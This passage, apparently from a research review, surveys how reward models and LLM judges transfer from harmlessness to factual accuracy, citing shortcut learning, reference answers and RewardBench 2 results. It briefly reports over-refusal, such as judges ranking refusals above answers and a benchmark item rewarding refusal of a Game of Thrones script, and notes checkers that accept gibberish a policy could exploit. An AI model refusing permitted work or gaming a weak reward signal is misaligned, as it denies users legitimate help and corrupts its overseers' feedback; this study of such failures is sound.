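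A few labels from the target task often helped much more. For most of the shifts that Clymer and colleagues examined, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with target examples completely changed how the judge generalised. The length rule was harder to change and persisted even when 10% of the training examples contradicted it. The training loss still fell almost to zero, so the model may have memorised the exceptions and kept the rule.

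### Judges trained to write verdicts

The GENIES judges were reward models with little training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found that generative judges also transfer poorly, even though they learn from thousands of written verdicts and keep the language model's ability to read instructions. The study tested four public judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. Each did well on its own test set but much worse on other test sets. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the worse response often looks better, they scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%.

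Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned the judges into task-specific classifiers. To test this, they trained three models on the same verdicts. One wrote its verdict as text, another used the same language model with a new scoring layer, and the third was DeBERTa, a text classifier about one-twentieth the size. On JudgeLM's test set, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, so generating text and using a much larger model added almost no accuracy.

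Their scores on Prometheus's data are even more telling. The three models' grades correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98, but with the correct grades at only 0.83 to 0.85. If each had learned the criterion and made its own random errors, they would have agreed with the correct grades more than with one another. They evidently shared errors, which they must have picked up from the data. (DeBERTa did fall well behind on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it.)

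For transfer, it matters whether such a judge still responds when the criterion in its prompt changes. Huang and colleagues tested Auto-J and Prometheus on factual accuracy, toxicity and safety, using each judge's usual prompt and a prompt adapted to the criterion.

| Test | Auto-J, adapted prompt | Auto-J, usual prompt | Prometheus, adapted prompt | Prometheus, usual prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
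| Factual accuracy, answers | 58.3% | 59.6% | 47.9% | 48.9% | 72.5% |
| Factual accuracy, summaries | 53.1% | 53.5% | 44.5% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| Factual accuracy, dialogue | 63.1% | 64.5% | 51.0% | 53.4% | 84.5% |
| Toxicity | 87.4% | 87.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| Safety | 86.9% | 71.8% | – | – | 98.8% |

Naming the criterion made accuracy slightly worse in eight of the nine comparisons and raised it by 15 points in the other, Auto-J on safety. Missing knowledge probably explains some of the shortfall on factual accuracy, since these are small models, but it can't explain why the instruction didn't help. Huang and colleagues saw the same rigidity when they told JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict. Both models kept to their trained format and gave no reasoning. Fine-tuning on one kind of verdict can therefore take away a prompted judge's ability to switch criteria.

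Training on correctness labels avoids the mismatch of criteria, but the judge can still learn things specific to its training set. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to tell right answers from wrong ones in competition mathematics and in multiple-choice questions across 14 fields. To remove easy cues, they took both answers in a pair from the same language model, so that the judge couldn't pick the right one by differences in style between models. They also gave a judge credit only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders.

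In one experiment, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones, even though the questions were the same. Retraining on the newer answers helped every judge, by up to 7.6 points on mathematics, so at least part of the loss came from what the old training data had taught. Stronger models may also make subtler mistakes, which could explain some of the loss. The retrained judges did nearly as well as the old ones on the older answers, and sometimes better.

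Singh and colleagues found that nearly all of the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, so the drop is due to the questions being new. A judge may have partly memorised which final answers were right, which would help only on familiar questions. The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, had the largest drops. These judges had trained on 70,000 mathematics pairs with verified labels for the criterion they were tested on, so they were much better prepared than a harmlessness judge facing its first factual question.

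### A judge that had learned the wrong thing perfectly

A judge that relies on a shortcut can still be highly accurate on held-out data, because that data usually contains the same shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports an extreme case. The judge had to read the log of an AI agent playing a text game and find the step where the agent went wrong. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one, and the judge has to compare this claim with an earlier step in which the book was missing. Ranking answers by factual accuracy is a different task, but it also requires checking claims against other information.

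The benchmark's makers had created the errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. As a side effect, the later steps contained no written reasoning, so in 310 of 311 runs the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two language models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the benchmark's labels and trained each twice. All four judges scored between 99.7% and 100% on runs from other tasks, while GPT-4.1, with only a prompt, scored 58.8%.

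Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning and left the error in place. The smaller fine-tuned judges lost 98 and 99 points, and the larger ones lost 31 and 36. No prompted judge lost more than 9, and the 8-billion-parameter model had lost only 4.5 before fine-tuning, so the added text was not especially confusing in itself. The fine-tuned judges lost no points when Xu and Gao reworded the faulty step.

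After the change, at most 8.4% of the judges' answers moved to the new last step, and the wrong answers were scattered between the error and the end, so the judges had not simply learned to pick the last step with reasoning. Their dependence on the cue was not apparent from their scores. The larger judges still got about two-thirds of the runs right without the cue. They may have been doing some real checking, or using another cue in the wording. A simple classifier found the error in all 311 runs from the wording alone, though it read each step in isolation and so couldn't check anything.

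Tests of factual accuracy, including the one in RewardBench 2, also often use errors written on instruction, and the instruction might leave traces in the wording. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes an automatic search for shortcuts in text data, found that length and formatting help predict the labels in other parts of RewardBench 2. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features it tried was significant, though the search can't detect every kind of cue. Puri and Prakash guarded against this problem in their experiment on harmful advice by testing their reward models on pairs written by a different language model from the one used for the training pairs, so a judge that had learned only the first model's style would have failed.

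### How the design of a reward model affects what it learns

Two reward models can learn different things from the same labels. The kind described so far, with a scoring layer on top of a language model, is an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the language model gives the response now, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. Developers who use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on ranked pairs without a separate judge, are in effect training a model of this kind.

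Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training pair changes the score of a response that the model hasn't seen. If training adjusts only the scoring layer, the change for an explicit model is

η · g · ⟨h(new), h(better) − h(worse)⟩.

Here h is the vector of numbers that represents a prompt and response inside the language model, η is the learning rate, and g is the probability that the model had assigned to the wrong ranking. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. To see what this means for transfer, apply the formula to a true and a false answer and subtract. Their score gap changes by

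η · g · ⟨h(true) − h(false), h(better) − h(worse)⟩.

A harmlessness label helps a judge rank answers by factual accuracy only if the language model represents "true rather than false" in roughly the same direction as "harmless rather than harmful". If the two directions are at right angles, the label has no effect on factual accuracy. If they point in opposing directions, as they might when the harmless response is a refusal and the true one is not, the label makes the judge less accurate. Tanwar and Atanasova saw this sort of damage when their harmlessness-only judges ranked refusals above answers on harmless prompts.

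For implicit models, the exact words matter as well. Raising the probability that a response begins with "Yes" leaves less probability for "Certainly", so a label in favour of one can lower the other's score. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, then reworded the responses. The explicit models ranked every reworded pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, because they had learned the original wording so closely that they nearly always preferred the reworded response that disagreed.

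They then ran a more realistic comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
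| Mathematics | A different mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models were better when the wording changed, but implicit ones were 10 points better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage. An implicit model starts training with a score of zero for every response, and therefore an accuracy of exactly 50%, so the advantage isn't left over from before training. It could still come from some surface feature that good chat responses share with correct solutions.

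The bottom row matters more for factual accuracy. Judges that ranked mathematical solutions almost perfectly were guessing when they ranked chat responses or code, whichever design they used. The code result is particularly discouraging because the labels there also concern correctness, so the judges had not learned a general preference for right answers from mathematics.

Puri and Prakash found another difference between scoring layers and probabilities. They fine-tuned the language models underlying their reward models on the same 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful advice, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the harmful and sound responses. The reward models had reversed their preferences, but none of the language models shifted nearly as far. A scoring layer seems to generalize further from its training, whether the effect is good or bad.

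### What the internal representations contain

In the formula for explicit models, everything depends on what h encodes. Researchers can investigate this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of a response from h while the judge stays frozen. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied probes for six properties, including harmlessness and correctness, to a range of public reward models.

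| Reward model | Harmlessness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 72.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5% | 72.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 74.5% |

Some of the probes may have learned nothing and given every response the more common label. That would explain why RM-Mistral-7B and RM-Gemma-2B, which are built on different language models, get exactly the same score on correctness, and why the two lowest harmlessness scores also match. In that case, 74.5% is the score for constant guessing on correctness, and none of the reward models in the paper's main table beats it, so the table would not show that any of them represents correctness well. The 90.9% on harmlessness is far above what guessing could explain.

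On a harder version of the test, which adds a middle label such as "partially correct", GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 87.3% on harmlessness and 51.5% on correctness. The gap partly reflects differences in difficulty and label noise, because the two tasks use different datasets. Still, one would expect such a gap if a judge can assess harmlessness from the text alone but needs outside knowledge to assess correctness.

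A poor probe result is weak evidence that the information is missing, because Huo and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data, and a longer run or a more complex classifier might have found more. A good result shows that the information is present in h, but the scoring layer may not use it. To address this, Huo and colleagues trained policies against ten reward models and compared the results with the probes. For each property, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. However, the reward models differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and more data could have improved the probes and the policies separately. A sharper test would hold the reward model fixed, remove the direction that encodes correctness from h, and check whether the ranking of true and false answers changes.

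## What judging factual and scientific accuracy requires

A judge that has learned exactly the right criterion can still rank answers badly, because it also needs the facts. It has to remember them, work them out or look them up. All three routes are open for the earlier question about water at 3,000 metres. A judge may remember that the boiling point there is about 90 °C, or find the figure in a table. It may also know that the air pressure at that height is about 69% of the pressure at sea level, and use the Clausius–Clapeyron relation between pressure and boiling point:

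1/T = 1/T₀ − (R/L) · ln(p/p₀).

Here p/p₀ is 0.69, T₀ is 373 K (the boiling point at sea level), R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole per kelvin, and L is the heat needed to vaporise a mole of water, about 40,700 joules. The result is 363 K, or 90 °C. For many questions, some of these methods are unavailable. A judge can't use a formula to find the capital of South Vietnam, for example, or look up an unpublished measurement in a table.

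The judges in the experiments below were mostly prompted language models or programs that compare answers with a key. None had been trained on harmlessness alone, so the results do not test transfer directly. They show what a judge needs in order to assess accuracy, regardless of how it got its criterion.

### Judges that don't know the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge depends on knowing the answer itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, an accounting standard. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. The company has paid $3,000 of that and must record the other $4,875 as an accrued expense. The arithmetic is easy, but a judge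 also has to know that the standard permits this simple treatment for low-value assets.

The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models, and collected 1,200 responses from six language models. Three annotators marked each response, counting it as wrong if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

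Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw a right and a wrong response to the same question, in both orders, and had to pick the right one. Krumdick and colleagues split the results by whether the judge had answered that question correctly when it was its own turn to respond. They report Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. For a choice between two equally likely options, κ = 2 × accuracy − 1, so a κ of 0.78 corresponds to about 89% accuracy and 0.30 to 65%. (The conversion is approximate here, because a judge that changed its mind with the order got a tie.)

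| Judge | No reference, judge could answer | No reference, judge could not | Expert's answer given, judge could answer | Expert's answer given, judge could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The judges did worse on questions they couldn't answer mostly because they had no correct answer to compare with. Such questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as longer calculations, but the judges did far better on them when given an expert's answer, and Llama 3.3 then did almost as well on them as on the rest. With expert answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could judge better than GPT-4o without them.

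Krumdick and colleagues also tested five reward models that ranked near the top of a standard leaderboard and that score responses without a reference answer. Some of these models, and some of the prompted judges that had no reference, did only about as well as simple measures of how many words a response shares with the expert's answer.

A judge that lacks a reference answer can try to write its own before grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this after finding that judges misgraded even basic math problems that they could solve. In the finance experiment, writing an answer first raised GPT-4o's κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer. On questions it could not answer, κ fell from 0.30 to 0.16 because the judge was comparing responses with its own wrong answer.

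The quality of a reference matters more than who wrote it. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average κ when grading single responses was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked. With an expert's answer edited to contain an error, it was 0.21, much worse than with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers that came with their MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

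On average, the judges also accepted wrong responses more often when they had written those responses themselves. This is a particular worry for AI feedback when the judge and the policy start from the same language model, because the judge is then likely to have learned the same falsehoods as the policy.

Partial knowledge also causes errors. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) set four small judges to accept answers only at high confidence. The judges accepted 54–92% of right answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13–45% of those about the capitals of former states such as the Ottoman Empire.

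### When checking is easier than answering

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a judge may be able to assess an answer it couldn't have produced. Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 was prime. It took almost a century for Leonhard Euler to find a factor, but anyone can now confirm that the number isn't prime by multiplying 641 by 6,700,417.

Checking is easy here because a judge can test the two factors without knowing how Euler found them. A written calculation or proof can also be checked, since each step should follow from the ones before it. A bare final answer offers no such evidence, so the judge must solve the problem or already know the result. An obscure fact is similarly hard to check. If a response gives a compound's melting point as 143 °C, a judge can't tell from the sentence whether it should have been 134 °C. Even an expert can say only whether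 an unpublished measurement is plausible.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied how language models check solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each of 15 models solved the problems and judged the solutions of all 15. A judge saw the problem and one solution but no answer key. It reasoned in writing, then declared the solution correct or incorrect.

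Problem difficulty mainly affected how often judges accepted correct solutions. In this experiment, judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty reward signals. Zhou and colleagues explain that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the one they are judging. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections they examined on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

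A simple model shows what this habit leads to. Suppose a judge accepts a response only if it matches the judge's own answer. Let s be the probability that the judge solves the problem, and c the probability that the judge and a wrong response give the same answer when the judge is wrong too. Then

share of right responses accepted = s

share of wrong responses rejected = 1 − (1 − s) · c.

If the judge always gets a three-option question wrong, s = 0, and if wrong answers are spread evenly over the two wrong options, c is 1/2. The judge then accepts none of the right responses and rejects half of the wrong ones, for an average of 25%, while a coin would average 50%. Zhou and colleagues saw below-chance averages on hard reasoning problems, many with three or four options, and they give this explanation. With ten options, c is 1/9 and the average rises to 44%, which is close to chance.

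Judges accept many wrong solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, especially from strong models. This contradicts another of the model's predictions, that judges will rarely accept such solutions because two wrong answers seldom coincide by chance. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Differences in difficulty don't explain the drop, since the comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. The two Qwen models might share some errors, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subject areas.

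Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake that stronger models make. Weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or stop before giving an answer. A strong model may overlook one case near the start and then reason consistently to a wrong result, so a judge that follows the argument line by line finds few errors. In an analysis of 98,782 wrong solutions, superficial errors were less common in stronger models, which supports this account. For the same reason, a policy should become harder to judge as it improves during training, though the experiment compared separate, fixed models.

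Models that could solve a problem did not always judge solutions to it accurately. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose almost linearly with its ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy averaged over right and wrong solutions levelled off at around 65%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points.

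Judges may also be swayed by signs of competence. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found that judges of mathematics tended to choose the better model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Simple features of the language, such as part-of-speech sequences, were enough to predict 70% of the judges' decisions. Trained judges learn similar shortcuts, but a judge can evidently have them without any training for the task.

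In the same experiments by Zhou and colleagues, two newer models that reason at length before answering got better at catching errors as problems became easier, while the ordinary models did not. Strong models' errors were still harder for the reasoning models to catch than weak models' errors.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared more recent judges' scores with reference scores on 224 solutions written by language models. The study counts a gap of 2 points or more as a meaningful mismatch. Its mean squared errors correspond to a typical gap of 1.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. So the best judges were usually close, but the choice of judge still mattered a great deal. In two of the cases the study describes from human students' solutions, the judge identified the student's key mistake but still gave too high a score. More knowledge would not fix this kind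 of error, because the judge had already found the flaw.

Formal proof goes further by removing the judge from the step-by-step checking. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a small program verifies every step. But it can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Formal checking also cannot verify a melting point or any other fact that has to come from observation.

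### Judging with an answer key

Giving a judge a reference answer changes its task from finding out what is true to just deciding whether two answers mean the same thing. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for reference-based judges, uses a prompt that tells the judge to rely only on the reference and not to verify the answer for itself.

Even this comparison can go wrong. The checkers that need the least computation are rule-based programs that extract the final answer and test whether it equals the key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three popular ones on answers to general science questions. The programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the right ones. Such a program may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", or 45° with π/4 radians. The three were designed for mathematics, where answers are more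 uniform, and there they accepted 86% of right answers on average. GPT-4o labelled the responses for these tests by comparing each with the key, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with human judgements on a sample of 1,000 (κ = 0.93).

A language model can handle such differences in wording, and it doesn't need to be large. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested a checker with 1.5 billion parameters that its developers had trained to compare answers. They gave it mathematics answers that a rule-based program had failed to accept. It recognised 86% of the right ones, and 90% of those it accepted were indeed right. This task is much easier than judging without a key, which is why such a small model can do it. (Some of these checkers also accept gibberish, a serious weakness once a policy trains against them.)

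Developers often combine grading by a program with grading by a language model. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first checks whether the answer to a search question exactly matches the reference. If it doesn't, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares the two and can still accept the answer. For mathematics, the language model is used only when the reference is a description that no program can match.

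All of this assumes that the answer key is right. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that labels individual steps in mathematical solutions. In another study they cover, researchers built a deliberately faulty dataset from answers that the key had marked wrong, but 16.4% of those answers turned out to be right. When the key is faulty, a judge that knows the subject can appear less accurate than one that simply follows instructions. Krumdick and colleagues found that some judges identified a deliberately wrong reference as wrong, overruled it and graded the response correctly, which would violate the *VerifyBench* prompt.

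New questions usually have no answer key. A judge with a search tool can look for a source, but it then has to decide whether the source is reliable and current, and whether it supports the claim.

### False, unsupported, outdated and contested claims

An answer key reduces accuracy to right or wrong, but a scientific claim can be faulty in several ways:

- "Mars has three moons" is false, because it has two.
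- A claim is unsupported if the response cites a study that measured something else, even if the claim happens to be true.
- "Jupiter has 79 known moons" is outdated. It matched the count in 2018, but astronomers have found more since.
- A response that states the universe's expansion rate as 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec, with no qualification, presents a contested figure as settled. Measurements based on the early universe give about 67, while many based on nearby stars and galaxies give about 73.

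A judge needs different information for each of these. It can reject the claim about Mars if it knows one fact. To spot an unsupported claim, it has to read the cited study. To spot an outdated claim, it has to know when the facts changed, which is difficult for a model whose training data ends at some date and contains more text about the old figure than the new one. For a contested claim, the judge has to know that experts disagree, and it should prefer a response that states the disagreement to one that confidently picks a side.

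Benchmarks rarely make all these distinctions. The table lists the labels used in the main accuracy tests described so far and in *ProfBench*, in which experts judged responses to professional questions.

| Test | What counts as right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | Every part of the response is correct | Human annotators with a written answer |
| Zhou and colleagues | The final answer matches the key | Matching programs, then language models |
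| Huang, Zeng and colleagues | The response agrees with the key | GPT-4o, with a human check on a sample |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | The response contains no factual errors | Two language models |
| *ProfBench* | The response meets a stated criterion | Experts in the field |

Comparing final answers, as Zhou and colleagues do, gives full credit to a lucky guess or a correct result from a faulty argument. It also penalises a response that has the current figure if the answer key is out of date. Researchers often remove contested cases from a dataset before testing a judge on it, as Krumdick and colleagues did when they dropped responses without a clear verdict. That is reasonable for a test that needs firm labels, but it makes the judge's task easier than it would be in practice. Some debatable cases may remain. IFRS 16 permits but does not require the simple treatment of the telephone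 lease, so an accountant could defend a response that used the full treatment, even though its figures would not match the key.

*ProfBench* comes closest to a test of scientific judging with expert labels. Experts assessed its more than 7,000 response-criterion pairs, which cover PhD-level physics and chemistry and MBA-level finance and consulting. Splitting the assessment of a long report into separate criteria can also make judging easier. A judge needs no physics to check whether a response "gives the boiling point as about 90 °C", because the expert who wrote that criterion has already supplied the answer.

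Even with criteria of this kind, judges make mistakes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge had a false-positive rate of 19.8% and a false-negative rate of 4.4% on science criteria, and rates of 10.3% and 6.8% on medical criteria. The experiment compared the judge with a panel of frontier models rather than with scientists, so the rates measure its disagreement with stronger judges. They don't measure mistakes that the whole panel shares, and there may be many. Another study in the survey found that nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because their errors overlapped so much.

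Expert labels are expensive, so one way to save money is to have a language model grade everything and use a few expert labels to correct its bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a limit on this approach when the goal is to measure a model's performance. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels to measure a new model's accuracy would still need at least 500. The limit applies most directly to the newest models, for which a more accurate judge may not exist.

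## One judge measured and trained on several criteria

Developers rarely want a judge for only one criterion, because a general assistant needs feedback on harmlessness, factual accuracy and much else, and getting it all from one model is cheaper. Most of the judges below learned from mixed labels or worked from a prompt. A few learned from labels for a single area, but the published results for those trained only on safety don't cover factual accuracy. The evidence about transfer from harmlessness to factual accuracy is therefore indirect, but the scores show whether judges that are good at one tend to be good at the other, and whether training on one criterion makes a judge worse at another.

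### Safety and factual accuracy on the same benchmark

*RewardBench 2*, which supplied the factuality test for Tanwar and Atanasova's experiment, also has 450 safety items in the same format as its 475 factuality items. Chance is again 25%. In a safety item, the right response declines the request, at least in part, and the other three comply. For example, one user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the right response refuses because of the risk of infection and scarring. A judge that always picked refusals would do very well on these items. On the factuality items, the judge has to spot false claims, such as a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes in a response about the difference between Test and one-day cricket.

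People checked every safety item. The factuality labels come from agreement between two language models, and people only spot-checked them, so a mistake both models make would count as a fact. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the safety items, the fewest in any part of the benchmark it reviewed. In one, the response labelled correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds.

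The table shows some of the judges with the highest average scores in *RewardBench 2*.

| Judge | Safety | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9% | 76.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 84.6% |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 91.3% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 75.5% |

LMUnit and Gemini 2.5 Flash score almost the same on safety but differ by 20 points on factual accuracy. All 21 judges in the paper's main table scored higher on safety than on factual accuracy, by 16 points on average. The correlation between the two scores across judges is only 0.02, so a developer choosing among these judges by safety score would learn almost nothing about how well they judge facts.

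That correlation probably understates the link in judges generally. The list includes only judges with high averages, which excludes any that were poor at both, and the safety scores all lie within 9 points of each other. The 16-point gap also depends on how hard the items are. The researchers found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes that language models made unprompted than with mistakes the models were told to make. More than half of the wrong factuality responses the researchers used were mistakes made on instruction. A policy in training makes its mistakes unprompted, so the benchmark may overstate how well judges assess factual accuracy.

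### Separating the effects of data and base model

Published judges differ in their training data, their size and the language model they started from, so the table can't show what makes one better at facts than another. To find out, the researchers trained 120 reward models and varied these things separately. They used the Tulu set of 270,000 ranked pairs labelled by GPT-4o and the Skywork set of 80,000 ranked pairs selected from existing preference datasets. The table below averages the best result for each of five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

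| Training data | Safety | Factual accuracy | Mathematics | All six areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 81.9% | 72.8% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| Skywork | 88.7% | 61.9% | 63.0% | 66.6% |
| Both | 86.3% | 74.8% | 63.1% | 70.3% |

For all five starting models, switching from Tulu to Skywork data raised safety by 5 to 9 points and lowered factual accuracy by 8 to 13. So labels that are better for training a judge on safety can be considerably worse for training it on facts. However, both datasets cover more than one criterion. There is also no untrained baseline, so Skywork data may still have improved factual accuracy somewhat.

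Dataset size may account for part of the difference, because the researchers found that training on a sample of either set gave worse judges, but it can't explain why the smaller set did better on safety. A more awkward possibility is that the Tulu judges learned partly to agree with GPT-4o, which labelled the Tulu pairs and also sorted the factuality responses into accurate and inaccurate. The researchers ran a check with a second language model, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

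Combining the datasets gave the best average for every starting model. It kept most of Skywork's advantage on safety and slightly beat Tulu on factual accuracy, so the two kinds of label did not conflict much. This agrees with the earlier results on mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data.

In mathematics, the choice of data made almost no difference on average, but the starting model mattered more. A judge built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics for its size, scored 71.6% with the combined data, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B, which has ten times as many parameters, scored 69.9%.

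With the combined data, moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised factual accuracy from 74.3% to 81.3%, while safety fell from 89.6% to 88.4%. The same increase in size within the Tulu family gave a similar result. We would expect this if judging facts takes knowledge, which larger models have more of, and judging these safety items mostly doesn't.

A judge can also inherit abilities from its language model's earlier chat training. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than the plain pretrained model raised the judge's safety score by 7 points and its factual accuracy score by 2. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the same change raised factual accuracy by 5 points but lowered safety by 3. If a judge trained on harmlessness were good at judging factual accuracy, its developers would need to rule out earlier chat training as the cause before crediting the harmlessness labels.

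### How well the scores predict a judge's usefulness

The study tested two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses to each prompt in tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality had the strongest correlation, which suggests that spotting errors is useful in many kinds of task.

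The results were different with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same starting policy, which scored 54.1 on a set of nine general tests, against each of 17 reward models. Four of them illustrate the difference.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
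| Tulu 3 8B, a poor training recipe | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The judge with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by about 6 points. The policy was itself a Tulu model, and the researchers conclude that a judge should start from the same family as the policy. Judges from the same family still did somewhat worse if their training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. When both the family and the prompts matched, judges with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced nearly the same result. A very low score reliably predicted a poor result, but a high score didn't guarantee a better policy. The nine tests measure general skill, so they don't show whether a judge's factuality score predicts how truthful the policy becomes.

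### Giving a judge a new criterion in words

A prompted judge can switch criteria without retraining. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested AI labels on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. On each task, policies trained on AI labels did about as well as policies trained on human labels. AI labels improved on a fine-tuned baseline even when the labelling model was identical to the starting policy. Taking rewards directly from the prompted model during reinforcement learning worked better than training a separate reward model. However, none of the three tasks isolates factual accuracy. A summary should be accurate, but people also prefer one summary to another because it is clearer or covers more.

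A judge can be given any criterion, but it won't necessarily apply them all equally well. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ranked the ten best judges of the time by helpfulness and by harmlessness, and found a correlation of −0.57 between the rankings. As with the correlation of 0.02, picking only top judges exaggerates the apparent trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of helpfulness, but it identified the most harmless response in only 52% of the harder items, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. Some prompted judges gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies, so a model's harmlessness training can interfere with judging harmlessness. The same study found that more complex written criteria for helpfulness tended to make judges less accurate.

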